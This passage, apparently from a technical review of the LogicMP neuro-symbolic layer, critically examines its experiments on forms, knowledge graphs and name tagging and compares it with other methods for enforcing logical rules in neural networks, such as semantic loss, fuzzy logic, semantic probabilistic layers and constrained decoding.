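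The paper does not report how much scores on the forms varied between runs. With eight runs per method, a gain of 1.3 points exceeds two standard errors if the standard deviation across runs is below 1.3 points. For long blocks, the standard deviation must be below 3.4 points. Luck in training is therefore unlikely to explain the gains from LogicMP, but it could easily explain the extra 0.1 and 0.2 points from combining it with the semantic loss. Repeated runs do not measure the uncertainty from having only 50 test pages, and a few pages with long paragraphs could strongly affect the long-block score.

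The semantic loss is a training penalty for outputs that break a rule. Its exact version and another method, the semantic probabilistic layer, both need an arithmetic circuit. Both failed here because the circuit for transitivity takes too long to compile beyond eight tokens. Xu and colleagues therefore wrote a relaxed version of the semantic loss that penalises each triplet of tokens separately. LogicMP beat this version, which they call "unrigorous", but was not compared with the exact semantic loss.

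LogicMP updates all 262,144 atoms of a 512-token form in 0.03 seconds on a graphics processor. Five iterations take about two billion multiplications, a small number for such hardware. The rule adds negligible time to a program that processes forms one at a time.

### Relational graphs

The graph experiments use three main datasets, each divided into five parts. Xu and colleagues also tested the layer on a toy example about smoking and friendship, where it gave the expected answers.

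| Dataset | Question | Objects per part | Ground atoms per part | Groundings per part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinship | Is this person male? | 62–266 | 50,000–920,000 | 550,000–39 million |
| UW-CSE | Who advises whom? | 82–300 | 15,000–95,000 | 9–121 million |
| Cora | Which bibliography entries match? | 600–670 | 140,000–175,000 | 339–621 billion |

The grounding counts for Cora are uncertain. They average 453 billion per part, but *Can Graph Neural Networks Help Logic Reasoning?* (2019), an earlier version of the ExpressGNN paper, gives an average of 457 million. The average numbers of objects and atoms match in the two papers, so one paper probably has the wrong unit. Billions are plausible because some Cora rules have five variables, and even 100 objects per variable would give 10 billion groundings.

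The measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. Computing it involves ranking all queries by predicted probability and moving down the list until every true answer has appeared. The area is roughly the average precision along the way. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of queries that are true.

| Method | Kinship | UW-CSE | Cora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling | 0.53 (smallest part only) | failed | failed |
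| Belief propagation, ordinary or lifted | 0.56 | 0.01 | failed |
| MC-SAT | 0.54–0.60 (four parts) | 0.04 | failed |
| HL-MRF | 1.00 (four parts) | 0.05 | failed |
| ExpressGNN's network without rules | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.44 |
| ExpressGNN trained with rules | 0.98 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| ExpressGNN's network with LogicMP | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.82 |

"Failed" means the method ran out of memory or took more than 24 hours. A hinge-loss Markov random field (HL-MRF) lets truth values lie anywhere between 0 and 1, which makes the search for the best world much easier.

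The network does so badly without rules because, as Zhang and colleagues explain, the training data contain no examples of the relation in the queries. The comparison between 0.01 and 0.30 on UW-CSE therefore shows that rules can replace missing labels. The form experiment tests how much rules add to a network that has labels, which the UW-CSE comparison does not measure.

#### Kinship

Kinship is a synthetic, noise-free dataset whose rules have no exceptions. For example, every father and every son is male. HL-MRF gets a perfect score on the four smallest parts, slightly ahead of LogicMP on two, but needs too much memory for the largest. The network with LogicMP scores between 0.98 and 1.00 on all five. The dataset tests whether a system can follow strict rules at scale, but not how it weighs rules against uncertain evidence.

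If about half of the people are male, belief propagation and MC-SAT rank them little better than chance. Both methods use the same rules as LogicMP, with the same weight of 1. The test compares the answers with the true genders. Nobody has computed the exact marginals, so we can't conclude from the scores that LogicMP's marginals are closer to them.

#### UW-CSE and Cora

The score of 0.30 on UW-CSE is almost three times ExpressGNN's 0.11 but still low. Averaged over the ranking, about 70% of the adviser relations the system proposes are wrong. The score of 0.82 on Cora is good enough for suggesting duplicates to a librarian, though probably not for merging entries automatically.

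Chance variation between training runs cannot explain LogicMP's gains over ExpressGNN in the graph experiments. Xu and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and the standard deviation averaged 0.03 on UW-CSE and 0.01 on Cora, while the gains were 0.19 and 0.18. LogicMP did better on all ten parts, by at least 0.09.

The design of the network also matters. Zhang and colleagues compared several combinations of ExpressGNN's two kinds of entity vector on Cora. The graph neural network's vectors alone, with 64 numbers each, gave an average score of 0.52. Trainable vectors of the same size gave 0.58, and using both kinds gave 0.64. Changing the network while keeping the same rules moved the score by up to 0.12, while switching from ExpressGNN's training to LogicMP's moved it by 0.18.

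### Better inference or more training?

The results on UW-CSE and Cora could come from better inference or from more training. Xu and colleagues trained LogicMP on 20 million groundings, compared with 16,000 in the original ExpressGNN work. The artificial intelligence part of UW-CSE has 73 million groundings, of which ExpressGNN was trained on at most 0.02% and LogicMP on up to 27%.

The table gives running times on UW-CSE in minutes. The times for the two neural methods include training, because the network learns each part of the dataset from scratch.

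| Part | Belief propagation | Lifted belief propagation | MC-SAT | HL-MRF | ExpressGNN, 16,000 groundings | LogicMP, 20 million groundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 408 | 321 | 172 | 135 | 14 | 101 |
| Graphics | 352 | 270 | 147 | 132 | 20 | 82 |
| Language | 37 | 32 | 14 | 18 | 5 | 64 |
| Systems | 457 | 525 | 196 | 178 | 7 | 85 |
| Theory | 190 | 243 | 86 | 72 | 13 | 70 |
| Average | 289 | 278 | 123 | 107 | 12 | 80 |

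Gibbs sampling took more than 24 hours on every part, and so did ExpressGNN with 20 million groundings.

With only 16,000 groundings, LogicMP takes less than a minute on every part, while ExpressGNN takes 12 minutes on average, but the paper reports no final score for this setting. LogicMP's score of 0.30 comes from training on 20 million groundings, which takes 80 minutes on average, still less than HL-MRF's 107. On the Language part, however, LogicMP takes 64 minutes, and all the older methods except Gibbs sampling finish sooner. The older methods ran on ordinary processors, while LogicMP used a graphics processor. Their scores on UW-CSE are so poor that their speed is of little use, but the table does not show that LogicMP is both faster than every other method and more accurate in the same setting.

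Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to the amount of training. Their learning curves on UW-CSE keep rising with more training, and they suggest that too little training lowered ExpressGNN's original score. Distillation with one mean-field step uses the same gradient from the rules as ExpressGNN, so ExpressGNN might improve similarly with enough training. At 12 minutes per 16,000 groundings, training it on 20 million groundings would take about ten days.

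Scores rose over the first few mean-field iterations before levelling off, which is some evidence that inference matters too. A clean comparison would report LogicMP's score after 16,000 groundings, or ExpressGNN's after 20 million. Without either, the experiments mainly show that fast parallel inference makes much longer training practical. That is an advantage, but it does not show that each inference step gives a better answer.

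Repeated distillation strengthens the rules, so a network trained on 20 million groundings may also follow them much more strictly than one trained on 16,000. This could account for some of the improvement. Running the same amount of training at several rule weights would help separate the effect of stronger rules from that of more training.

#### How large is the speed-up?

In Xu and colleagues' tests, most of the speed-up came from replacing the loop over groundings with parallel einsums. Choosing a better multiplication order and skipping combinations in which a premise is false also helped, but less.

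The LogicMP paper describes the method as about ten times faster than ExpressGNN and says it takes 1 millisecond per grounding. The running times imply a larger gap. ExpressGNN took 12 minutes for 16,000 groundings, or 45 milliseconds each, while LogicMP took 80 minutes for 20 million, or about 0.24 milliseconds each. Start-up time, which makes up a larger share of a short run, may explain part of the difference.

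The comparison also seems to combine new results with ones from 2019. Its scores and times for the older methods and ExpressGNN match those in *Can Graph Neural Networks Help Logic Reasoning?*, except for one HL-MRF score of 0.09 instead of 0.06. Zhang and colleagues used an Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, whereas Xu and colleagues list an older model, the P100. The hardware probably did not favour LogicMP, but the times are not directly comparable.

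The LogicMP experiments on graphs don't include MLN4KB, a more recent Markov logic engine for large knowledge bases that avoids approximation. Fang, Liu and colleagues report that it runs more than 1,000 times faster than existing engines on some datasets when missing facts may be true or false, an assumption the LogicMP experiments share. MLN4KB searches for the most probable world and can learn rule weights, but it is not a layer inside a neural network. It would still be a better test of LogicMP's speed on graphs than methods from 2019 or earlier.

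### Rules when training facts are scarce

LogicMP's graph experiments give the network no labels for the queried relation, so they cannot show how the value of rules changes as labels become available. ExpressGNN's results on FB15K-237, a much larger knowledge graph, give some idea. The task is to complete facts by ranking all possible answers. Each query scores 1 if the correct answer comes first, one half if it comes second, and so on, and the average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank.

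Zhang and colleagues gave every method the same background facts and varied the training data from none to the full set. With no training data, ExpressGNN scored 0.42 and RotatE, the best method without rules, scored 0.25. With the full set, they scored 0.45 and 0.34. Rules thus helped even with all the training data, but they helped more when data were scarce.

The test with no training data may be less strict than it appears. Zhang and colleagues used a program called Neural LP to extract the rules from the training set. If they used the full training set, the rules contained information from facts unavailable to the other methods.

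The earlier version of the paper includes a harder test on relations that do not occur in the training set. ExpressGNN scored 0.18, compared with 0.01 for Neural LP and 0.00 for two methods without rules. ExpressGNN could answer because its rules linked the new relations to familiar ones, while the other methods had no such link. The test therefore shows the value of a suitable rule, but it does not show how to get one for a truly new relation.

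Scores on this dataset also depend on how carefully researchers set up the competing methods. TransE, one of the methods without rules, scored 0.28 with the full data in *Can Graph Neural Networks Help Logic Reasoning?* and 0.33 in the later paper. This 0.05 difference is larger than the 0.04 ExpressGNN gained from learning rule weights.

### Names in news text

The text experiment uses CoNLL-2003, a standard benchmark in which a system finds names in text and assigns each to one of four categories, such as person or location. The network tags each word in a name with the name's category and the word's position: beginning, inside, end, or single for a one-word name. Words outside names get the tag O, for a total of 17 tags.

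The adjacent-label rules specify which tags can follow each other. For example, if a word begins or continues a person's name, the next word must continue or end that name. Another rule is that names in the same list usually belong to the same category. In the list "1. Juventus, 2. Barcelona", "Barcelona" could refer to the city, but it probably means the football club because Juventus is one.

All the methods start from a BLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions. The CRF rows add a conditional random field, which learns from data how well each pair of tags fits together. Logic distillation, an earlier method, trains the network to imitate a version of itself corrected by rules.

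| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| BLSTM | 89.98 |
| BLSTM with a dictionary of names | 90.77 |
| BLSTM with a CRF, exact inference | 90.94 |
| BLSTM with a CRF, mean-field inference | 91.07 |
| BLSTM with a relaxed semantic loss | 90.38 |
| Logic distillation, adjacent-label rules | 89.80 alone, 91.11 with rules applied |
| Logic distillation, adjacent-label and list rules | 89.93 alone, 91.18 with rules applied |
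| LogicMP, adjacent-label rules | 91.25 |
| LogicMP, adjacent-label and list rules | 91.42 |

LogicMP scores 1.44 points higher than the plain network, but a CRF with mean-field inference gains 1.09 points without any written rules. With only the adjacent-label rules, LogicMP scores 0.18 points higher than this CRF, and the list rule adds another 0.17. LogicMP scores 0.24 points higher than logic distillation with the same rules.

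These differences are too small to rank the methods with confidence. Xu and colleagues don't report the number of runs or how much the scores varied in this experiment, and the rows of their table cite several papers. If they took the scores from those papers, differences in word vectors or training settings could matter as much as how each method handles rules. They say they aimed to show that the rules can be applied to text, not to set a record.

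The gain is larger on samples with a list, where F1 rises from 94.68 to 97.41, removing about half of the remaining error. The list rule should help on these samples, so the result supports the idea that the layer works as intended. But the paper does not give the number of such samples or specify whether 94.68 is the score of the plain network or of LogicMP without the list rule. If it is the score without the list rule, and the rule changed nothing elsewhere, the overall gain of 0.17 implies that only about 6% of the names are in lists.

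The list rule is also misprinted, at least if it is meant to express this idea. For locations it reads:

label(i) is a location ∧ samelist(i,j) ⇔ label(j) is a location

Because ⇔ works in both directions, the printed rule would require every other word i to be a location in the same list whenever word j is a location. The natural version is that if i and j are in the same list, one is a location exactly when the other is. The printed rule also omits the tag for one-word names such as "Barcelona". The improvement on lists suggests that the program used a better version.

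#### Did circuit methods have to fail?

Xu and colleagues list the exact semantic loss and the semantic probabilistic layer as failing on this benchmark too. For forms, they attribute the failure to the compilation times for transitivity. That explanation does not apply to the adjacent-label rules, because these link only neighbouring words and so form a chain, on which exact inference is fast.

The standard method moves through the sentence one word at a time. For each of the 17 tags, it stores the total weight of all taggings so far that end in that tag. To add the next word, it combines each total with each of the 17 possible next tags, leaving out combinations the rules forbid. This takes 289 steps per word, or about 14,000 steps for a 50-word sentence, which has about 3 × 10^61 possible taggings.

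These steps use only additions and multiplications, so they form an arithmetic circuit whose size grows linearly with sentence length. The results in the row for exact CRF inference come from the same kind of calculation, which shows that it is practical here. A general-purpose compiler might still fail if it encodes the tags badly, but that would be a flaw in the implementation rather than a limit of circuits.

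The list rule complicates the calculation because it can link distant words. As a strict rule, though, it only requires storing one more thing, the category of the current list, so a sentence with one list would need a few times as many steps. The evidence that LogicMP can handle rules that circuits cannot therefore comes from transitivity on long forms, not from text.

### Newer networks and independent tests

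The form reader and the name tagger both use old networks. LayoutLM dates from 2020, and pretrained language models were already replacing recurrent networks when BERT appeared in 2018. BERT scored 92.8 on CoNLL-2003 without written rules, and later models have passed 94. Switching from the recurrent network to BERT therefore improved the score about twice as much as adding LogicMP to the recurrent network. On FUNSD, LayoutLMv3 reached about 92 in 2022, but that score is not directly comparable with 83.3 because LayoutLMv3 receives the position of each text segment, not just of each word. Segment positions reveal part of the grouping that LogicMP has to predict.

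Xu and colleagues tested only one network per task, so it is uncertain whether the rules would still help these stronger models. A better network leaves fewer errors for the rules to correct. Qu and Tang found that pLogicNet's rules greatly improved the results of a weak network but added only half a point to those of a stronger one. Adjacent-label rules would probably add little to a strong tagger, because it rarely produces an impossible sequence.

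A consistency rule is more promising for long blocks. A network that judged 99.6% of pairs correctly would get all 190 pairs right in only about half of the blocks with 20 tokens, again assuming independent errors. This is only a rough estimate because real errors tend to occur together, but it suggests that a consistency rule could still help when accuracy on single pairs is high.

Many current systems for reading forms are multimodal chat models, which return text instead of a score for each pair of tokens. LogicMP needs those scores as input, so a developer would have to add and train a layer that scores the pairs, as Xu and colleagues did with LayoutLM. Testing the model on the same pages with and without LogicMP would then be the most direct way to find out whether the rule is still useful.

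None of the LogicMP results appear to have been independently replicated. The code for the graph experiments is public, so other researchers could repeat them and add the missing comparison at equal training. The form experiment would be harder to repeat because the team could not release all of the code. That experiment also provides the strongest case for LogicMP, because its single rule is exact, circuits cannot handle the rule at that length, and the network has labels to learn from.

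## Other ways to put rules into a network, and what they guarantee

Alternatives to LogicMP differ mainly in whether they still apply the rules after training and whether they make violations impossible or only less likely. Methods with stronger guarantees usually support a narrower range of rules or need much more computation.

### Penalties during training

The simplest approach adds a penalty to the training loss for predictions that conflict with a rule. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, define the semantic loss of a rule α, up to a constant factor, as

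L(α, p) = −log Σ_{v obeys α} ( Π_{i true in v} pᵢ · Π_{i false in v} (1 − pᵢ) )

where pᵢ is the network's probability for atom i. The sum is the probability that a world drawn from the network's independent outputs obeys the rule. The developer multiplies the semantic loss by a chosen weight and adds it to the ordinary loss.

In the three-atom example, the only world that violates x ∧ y ⇒ z has probability 0.567 under the network's independent outputs. The permitted worlds therefore have a total probability of 0.433, and the loss is −log 0.433, or 0.84.

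The slope of the semantic loss with respect to an atom's logit is the network's marginal minus the exact marginal under a hard rule. The slope is 0.27 − 0.62 = −0.35 for z and 0.88 − 0.72 = 0.16 for x and y, so training raises z and lowers x and y by about half as much each. A Markov logic layer moves the three atoms in the same directions, but it corrects the prediction, while the semantic loss changes the network's parameters.

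The semantic loss needs no labels, so it can also use unlabelled data. For an image classifier, the rule "exactly one class is true" rewards a confident choice on every image. With 100 labelled handwritten digits, adding this loss raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. A penalty for uncertainty that used no logic reached 96.3%, so most of the gain came from making the classifier more confident. When all the training images were labelled, the semantic loss made almost no difference.

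Rules about structured outputs are a harder test. In one task, a network had to mark the edges of the shortest path through a 4 × 4 grid with some edges missing. The semantic loss raised the share of valid paths from 7.0% to 69.9%. In another, the network ranked four types of sushi by a person's preferences, and the share of valid rankings rose from 2.7% to 55.3%. Many outputs still broke the rules, because nothing enforces them after training.

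The exact semantic loss also needs the weighted count that is intractable for transitivity on long forms.

#### Fuzzy logic

Fuzzy logic gives statements truth values between 0 and 1 and replaces "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic. One common choice uses ab for "a and b", a + b − ab for "a or b", and 1 − a for "not a". *Logic Tensor Networks* (2020) builds a training loss from the truth values of a set of first-order rules.

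Quantifiers become averages. *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), which applies the method to records such as loan applications, gives these formulas for n groundings with truth values u₁ to uₙ:

- for all: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − uᵢ)^p )^(1/p)
- there is some: ( (1/n) Σ uᵢ^p )^(1/p)

A larger p makes the "for all" statement stricter. If three groundings have truth values of 1, 1 and 0.4, the statement has a truth value of 0.80 with p = 1 and 0.65 with p = 2. As p grows, the value approaches 0.4, the truth value of the worst grounding.

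These losses take little compute and can handle "there is some", but because they average over groundings, a rule can have a high truth value despite many violations. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 134 million transitivity groundings on a long form is completely false and the rest are completely true. With p = 2, the rule has a truth value of 0.99 even though about 13,000 groundings are false.

Equivalent ways of writing a rule can also give different values. With both atoms at 0.5, "x if and only if y" has a truth value of 0.56 when written as two implications and 0.44 when written as "both or neither". The semantic loss always uses the exact probability, here 0.5, because it depends only on which worlds the rule permits. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one class is true", one always had the value 1 and the other stayed within 0.01 of 1, so neither gave a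 useful training signal. *logLTN* (Badreddine, Serafini and Spranger, 2023) addresses a related problem, that some fuzzy operators train much better than others, by computing whole formulas with logarithms.

A crude approximation can still be good enough for learning. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) tests methods that multiply the probabilities of a rule's parts as if the parts were independent. The tasks involve Sudoku boards made of digit images and deciding whether all the objects in a scene differ. The networks recognised close to 99% of the digits or objects, about as many as with more accurate methods.

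The same shortcut did much worse on arithmetic with long numbers. In a sum, the digit carried out of one column must equal the digit carried into the next. If the loss treats the columns separately, these two digits can differ, and the correct total then provides less information about which digits the network misread.

### Convex relaxations

Hinge-loss Markov random fields also use truth values between 0 and 1, but they apply the rules at prediction time. Probabilistic soft logic is a language for writing such models as weighted first-order rules. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015) show in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic* that approaches from randomised algorithms, graphical models and fuzzy logic all lead to the same objective.

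In probabilistic soft logic, the usual penalty for violating x ∧ y ⇒ z is the rule weight times max(0, x + y − 1 − z). It is zero when z is at least x + y − 1 and grows linearly as z falls below that. A sum of these penalties is convex, so a search for its minimum cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum, unlike mean-field inference, which can. *NeuPSL* (2022) combines probabilistic soft logic with neural networks.

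The best soft answer can still break the rule after rounding. Suppose the model also penalises the squared distance from the network's probabilities, which are 0.88 for x and y and 0.27 for z. With any rule weight above about 0.33, the optimum is 0.72 for x and y and 0.43 for z. The rule's penalty is then zero, so raising the weight further doesn't change the optimum. But rounding at one half gives yes for x and y and no for z, which is the one combination the rule forbids.

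### Layers that rule out violations

A semantic probabilistic layer replaces the last layer of a network and gives forbidden outputs a probability of exactly zero. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, define the probability of an output y for an input x as

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here q is a distribution whose parameters come from the network, and c is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 if it does not. Z(x) is the sum of q · c over all outputs. If y breaks the rule, the numerator is zero, so p(y | x) is zero whatever the network computes. Training cannot weaken the guarantee because c has no trainable parameters. The guarantee requires only that q give some probability to at least one permitted output, so that Z(x) is positive.

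In the three-atom example, if q is the network's independent distribution, the layer removes the world "yes, yes, no" and divides the other seven probabilities by 0.433, which gives the exact hard-rule distribution.

The guarantee applies to complete outputs. A system that thresholds each marginal separately can still break the rule, as in the date example, where three valid groupings produced an invalid set of answers. Ahmed and colleagues therefore search for the most probable complete output.

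Both q and c are circuits, and computing the probability takes time proportional to the product of their sizes. The circuit for q can also mix several independent distributions, so it can represent correlations that are not part of the rule. The table gives the results of Ahmed and colleagues.

| Task | Semantic loss: exactly right | Semantic loss: valid | Semantic probabilistic layer: exactly right | Semantic probabilistic layer: valid |
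|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths on a 4 × 4 grid | 28.5% | 75.2% | 37.6% | 100% |
| Sushi rankings | 15.0% | 69.8% | 20.8% | 100% |
| Cheapest paths on 12 × 12 maps from the game Warcraft II | 59.4% | 61.2% | 78.2% | 100% |

The semantic loss does better here than in the experiments of Xu, Zhang and colleagues, who reported 69.9% valid paths and 55.3% valid rankings. An output can also be valid but wrong, as most of the paths on the small grid are. On the Warcraft maps, the layer found the whole path more often than the semantic loss but classified slightly fewer individual squares correctly, 96.3% compared with 97.7%.

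#### Hierarchies

Simpler rules do not need a circuit. In a hierarchy of classes, every cat is an animal, so "animal" should never have a lower probability than "cat". *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2020) enforces this by giving each class the maximum of its own score and the scores of its subclasses. If "cat" has 0.8 and "animal" has 0.6, the layer raises "animal" to 0.8, so any cut-off shared by both classes that accepts "cat" also accepts "animal".

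The maximum can mislead ordinary training. Suppose a picture shows a dog, but the output for "animal" comes from the score for "cat". Rewarding a high "animal" output would then raise the wrong score. *GHiML* (2026), a study of sea-floor images, explains that a modified loss prevents this by ignoring subclasses labelled as absent when computing the loss for a class labelled as present. *GHiML* describes the method as still the predominant one for such hierarchies.

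On 12 datasets with class hierarchies, the predictions of both this layer and the semantic probabilistic layer always satisfied the rules. On 11 of them, the semantic probabilistic layer predicted the full set of labels correctly significantly more often. For example, on images of microscopic algae it did so 58.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the other layer.

*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (2021) extends the approach to rules that derive one class from the presence or absence of several others. According to Ahmed and colleagues, it still covers only a restricted family of rules.

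The same idea can guarantee transitivity on a long form by raising each score C(a,c) to the smaller of C(a,b) and C(b,c) wherever it is lower, and repeating until no score changes. The answers are then transitive at any cut-off. A standard algorithm needs about 134 million simple steps to do this for 512 tokens. In the date example, the score for "February" and "1998" rises from 0.4 to 0.9.

However, this method only raises scores, so a single wrong link can merge two blocks, as in Datalog. Obeying transitivity therefore takes little computation, but more is needed to weigh the evidence for a link against the evidence that it is a mistake, which LogicMP does approximately.

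#### Positions and other continuous quantities

*A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) applies the construction q · c / Z to continuous quantities, such as a pedestrian's future position. Its layer, PAL, accepts any combination of linear inequalities joined by "and", "or" and "not", so a rule can describe the walkable part of a map with several obstacles.

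For continuous quantities, Z is an integral. PAL builds q from polynomials, which a program can integrate exactly over regions with straight edges. The network changes only the coefficients, so the program can integrate each power term once before training and reuse the results for every input. This integration took 17 seconds for the largest polynomial on a complicated map.

Kurscheidt and colleagues tested PAL on the paths of pedestrians, cyclists and cars in two campus scenes, where they marked the obstacles by hand. PAL never gave probability to a forbidden position. A network that predicts a mixture of bell curves gave forbidden positions 14–21% of the probability on average. DeepSeaProbLog, which encourages compliance during training, gave them 36–49%. PAL also gave the actual future positions a higher likelihood than either alternative did. But these predictions had only two coordinates,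 and the integrals become much harder to compute with more coordinates.

### Cheaper circuits

Recent work has made circuits faster to evaluate, but building them is still hard. Their irregular structure suits graphics processors poorly. *KLay* (Maene, Derkinderen and Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) arranges the nodes in layers so that each layer depends only on the one before it, which lets the processor evaluate all the nodes in a layer in parallel.

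*KLay* cut the time for one forward and backward pass on 128 examples from 18.9 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds on the same graphics card, using a circuit of 1.1 million nodes that encodes the Warcraft paths. The neural network itself took 2.8 milliseconds. The slower method evaluated the nodes one by one, which was standard practice in this field. *KLay* does not make compilation easier, so it cannot help with a transitivity circuit that cannot be compiled.

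If compilation takes too long, a program can stop early and use the part it has finished. The total probability of the permitted worlds found so far is a lower bound on the probability that the rule holds. One minus the total probability of the forbidden worlds found so far is an upper bound.

A lower bound alone can push training in the wrong direction. Suppose the compiler has examined only the worlds of the three-atom example in which x is true. The lower bound is 0.31, and increasing the probability of x raises it because x is true in every world found so far, even though the rule becomes less likely to hold. The upper bound is 0.43 and correctly falls as the probability of x rises, because the compiler has already found the only forbidden world.

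Dierckx, Dubray and Nijssen use both lower and upper bounds, as they explain in AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026). This limits the error in the gradient, although the gradient can still point the wrong way. They have tested the method on learning the parameters of Bayesian networks, a type of probabilistic model, but not yet in a complete system with a neural network.

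*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* approximates the circuit itself. It represents a rule as a tensor train, which has a small matrix for each possible value of each variable. Multiplying the matrices for a set of values gives approximately 1 if the values obey the rule and approximately 0 if they do not. Combining two rules multiplies the sizes of their matrices, so the program compresses the result after some of the steps.

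A standard 9 × 9 Sudoku has 810 rules, each requiring two cells to differ, and no known exact compiler can handle all of them together. The compressed tensor trains estimated the number of valid boards far more accurately than earlier approximations, although some heavily compressed versions gave nearly the right count but did not separate valid boards from invalid ones. On arithmetic and counting tasks, the method matched exact circuits where those were feasible and gave much better learning results than the independence shortcut on larger problems. But a semantic probabilistic layer built from an approximate circuit would lose its guarantee, because forbidden outputs would have values close to zero, not exactly zero.

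### Rules for generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible tokens. Constrained decoding removes every token that could not lead to a permitted text and rescales the probabilities of the rest. The text then always obeys the rule, unless a length limit cuts it off.

Constrained decoding suits rules that a program can check from left to right, such as the required fields in JSON, a common format for structured data. OpenAI reported in August 2024 that training alone had brought its model to 93% on an internal test of complex JSON formats, and that constrained decoding raised this to 100%. The method guarantees only the format, so the values in the fields can still be wrong.

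Removing tokens one step at a time also distorts the probabilities. Suppose a model writes the answers for x, y and z in order, with probabilities of "yes" of 0.88, 0.88 and 0.27. The constraint has no effect until the model has written "yes, yes", and then it forces a third "yes". This gives the all-yes answer a probability of 0.78, compared with 0.48 under the exact hard-rule distribution.

A correct method has to favour early tokens that leave more probability for permitted endings. *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Kung et al., 2024) estimates this probability with a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that is trained to imitate the language model and allows fast exact calculation. In a human evaluation of text written under logical constraints, a 7-billion-parameter model using this method had a satisfaction rate more than 30% higher than GPT-4's.

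### The methods compared

LogicMP accepts general rules on large domains and applies them at prediction time, but it does not guarantee that the output obeys them.

| Method | What it computes | When the rule acts | Suitable rules | Guarantee at use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic loss | Exact probability that independent outputs obey the rule | Training | Propositional rules with a manageable circuit | None | Compiling the circuit |
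| Fuzzy losses | Truth values between 0 and 1 | Training | First-order rules, including "there is some" | None | Low per grounding |
| Probabilistic soft logic | Best soft truth values | Use, and training if combined with a network | Weighted first-order rules | Finds the best soft answer, but rounding can break a rule | Memory for all groundings |
| Semantic probabilistic layer | Exact distribution over permitted outputs | Training and use | Propositional rules with a manageable circuit | No complete output breaks the rule | Compiling the circuit |
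| Maximum layer for hierarchies | Highest score among a class and its subclasses | Training and use | Hierarchies and some other implications | Obeys the rule at any shared cut-off | Very low |
| PAL | Exact density over a permitted region | Training and use | Combinations of linear inequalities | No probability outside the region | Integration, which limits the number of dimensions |
| Constrained decoding | Permitted next tokens | Use | Formats a program can check from left to right | Finished text obeys the format | Low without look-ahead |
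| Mean-field layer (LogicMP) | Approximate marginals | Use, and training if end to end | Weighted "for all" rules on large domains | None | A few tensor operations per rule and iteration |

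## Whether the output obeys the rules

LogicMP does not guarantee that its answers obey the rules, though they might nearly always do so. How often they do depends on the rule's weight, the replacement of the joint distribution with a product of marginals, the number of updates, and the rounding of each marginal at one half, any of which can lead to a violation.

### From rule to answer

In the traffic light example, the rule is ¬red ∨ ¬green. Given a blurred photograph, the network assigns each lamp a logit of 3, which is a probability of 0.95 of being on. If the rule has a weight of 4, the joint model gives probability 0.41 to "only red", 0.41 to "only green", 0.15 to "both" and 0.02 to "neither". The table shows the answers a system could draw from this model.

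| Method | Probability that each lamp is on | Answer | Obeys the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone, rounded | 0.95 | both on | no |
| Most probable world | not used | one lamp on (a tie) | yes |
| Exact marginals, rounded | 0.57 | both on | no |
| Mean-field after five updates, rounded | 0.45 | both off | yes |
| Mean-field at its limit, rounded | 0.62 | both on | no |

Rounding the exact marginals sets each lamp to on, its more likely state. This minimises the expected number of wrong lamps, but the combined answer breaks the rule and has a probability of only 0.15 under the model.

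The answer after five updates, "both off", obeys the rule by luck. The probabilities are still oscillating around their limit, and a sixth update would bring both to 0.77 and break the rule again. "Both off" is also the least probable of the four worlds.

If the updates converge, a higher weight makes violations rarer. Rounding the marginals of a product distribution gives its most probable world. If that world breaks a grounding of transitivity, each of the three rounded answers involved has a probability of at least 1/2, so the product distribution gives that violation a probability of at least 1/8. Therefore, if every grounding has less than a 1/8 chance of failing under the product distribution, the rounded answers obey them all.

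Exact marginals lack this property, as the date with three possible groupings showed. The overconfidence of mean-field inference under strong rules therefore helps, because it pushes the marginals towards a single consistent answer. In the three-atom example, the settled mean-field marginals round to a permitted answer once the weight exceeds about 1.6, compared with 1.7 for the exact marginals.

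### Measuring violations

Xu and colleagues report F1, ranking scores and running times, and show pictures of four forms. Their conference slides repeat the main score tables. Neither the paper nor the slides give a violation rate.

The pictures show the grid of pair predictions, in which correct blocks typically appear as squares. Xu and colleagues describe the plain network's grids as incoherent and LogicMP's as successfully repaired. This is evidence that the layer works as intended on these forms, but four chosen examples don't show how often it does. A single wrong cell among 262,144 is also easy to miss.

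Counting violations would have been cheap. If R is the rounded grid, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the number of violated groundings is

Σ (R·R)(a,c) · (1 − R(a,c))

summed over all a and c. This takes one matrix multiplication, while each LogicMP iteration takes three.

The share of violated groundings is more informative when it is calculated only over groundings whose premise is true. Suppose a form has 512 tokens in blocks of about ten, and the only error is a link, in both directions, between two tokens from different blocks. This error violates 36 of the 134 million groundings, or 0.00003%. But most of the 134 million hold only because their premise is false. Only about 51,000 have a true premise, and the violations are 0.07% of those.

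The share of documents with at least one violation matters more to someone who processes forms. The form above fails by this measure because its predictions do not correspond to any division into blocks.

Neither measure is enough without accuracy, because a network that always answers "no" never violates transitivity. Researchers could vary the rule weight and plot F1 against the violation rate. They could instead repair every method's output until no violations remain and then compare F1, which would show whether LogicMP finds better blocks than a plain network with a simple repair step.

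### How often ordinary networks break stated rules

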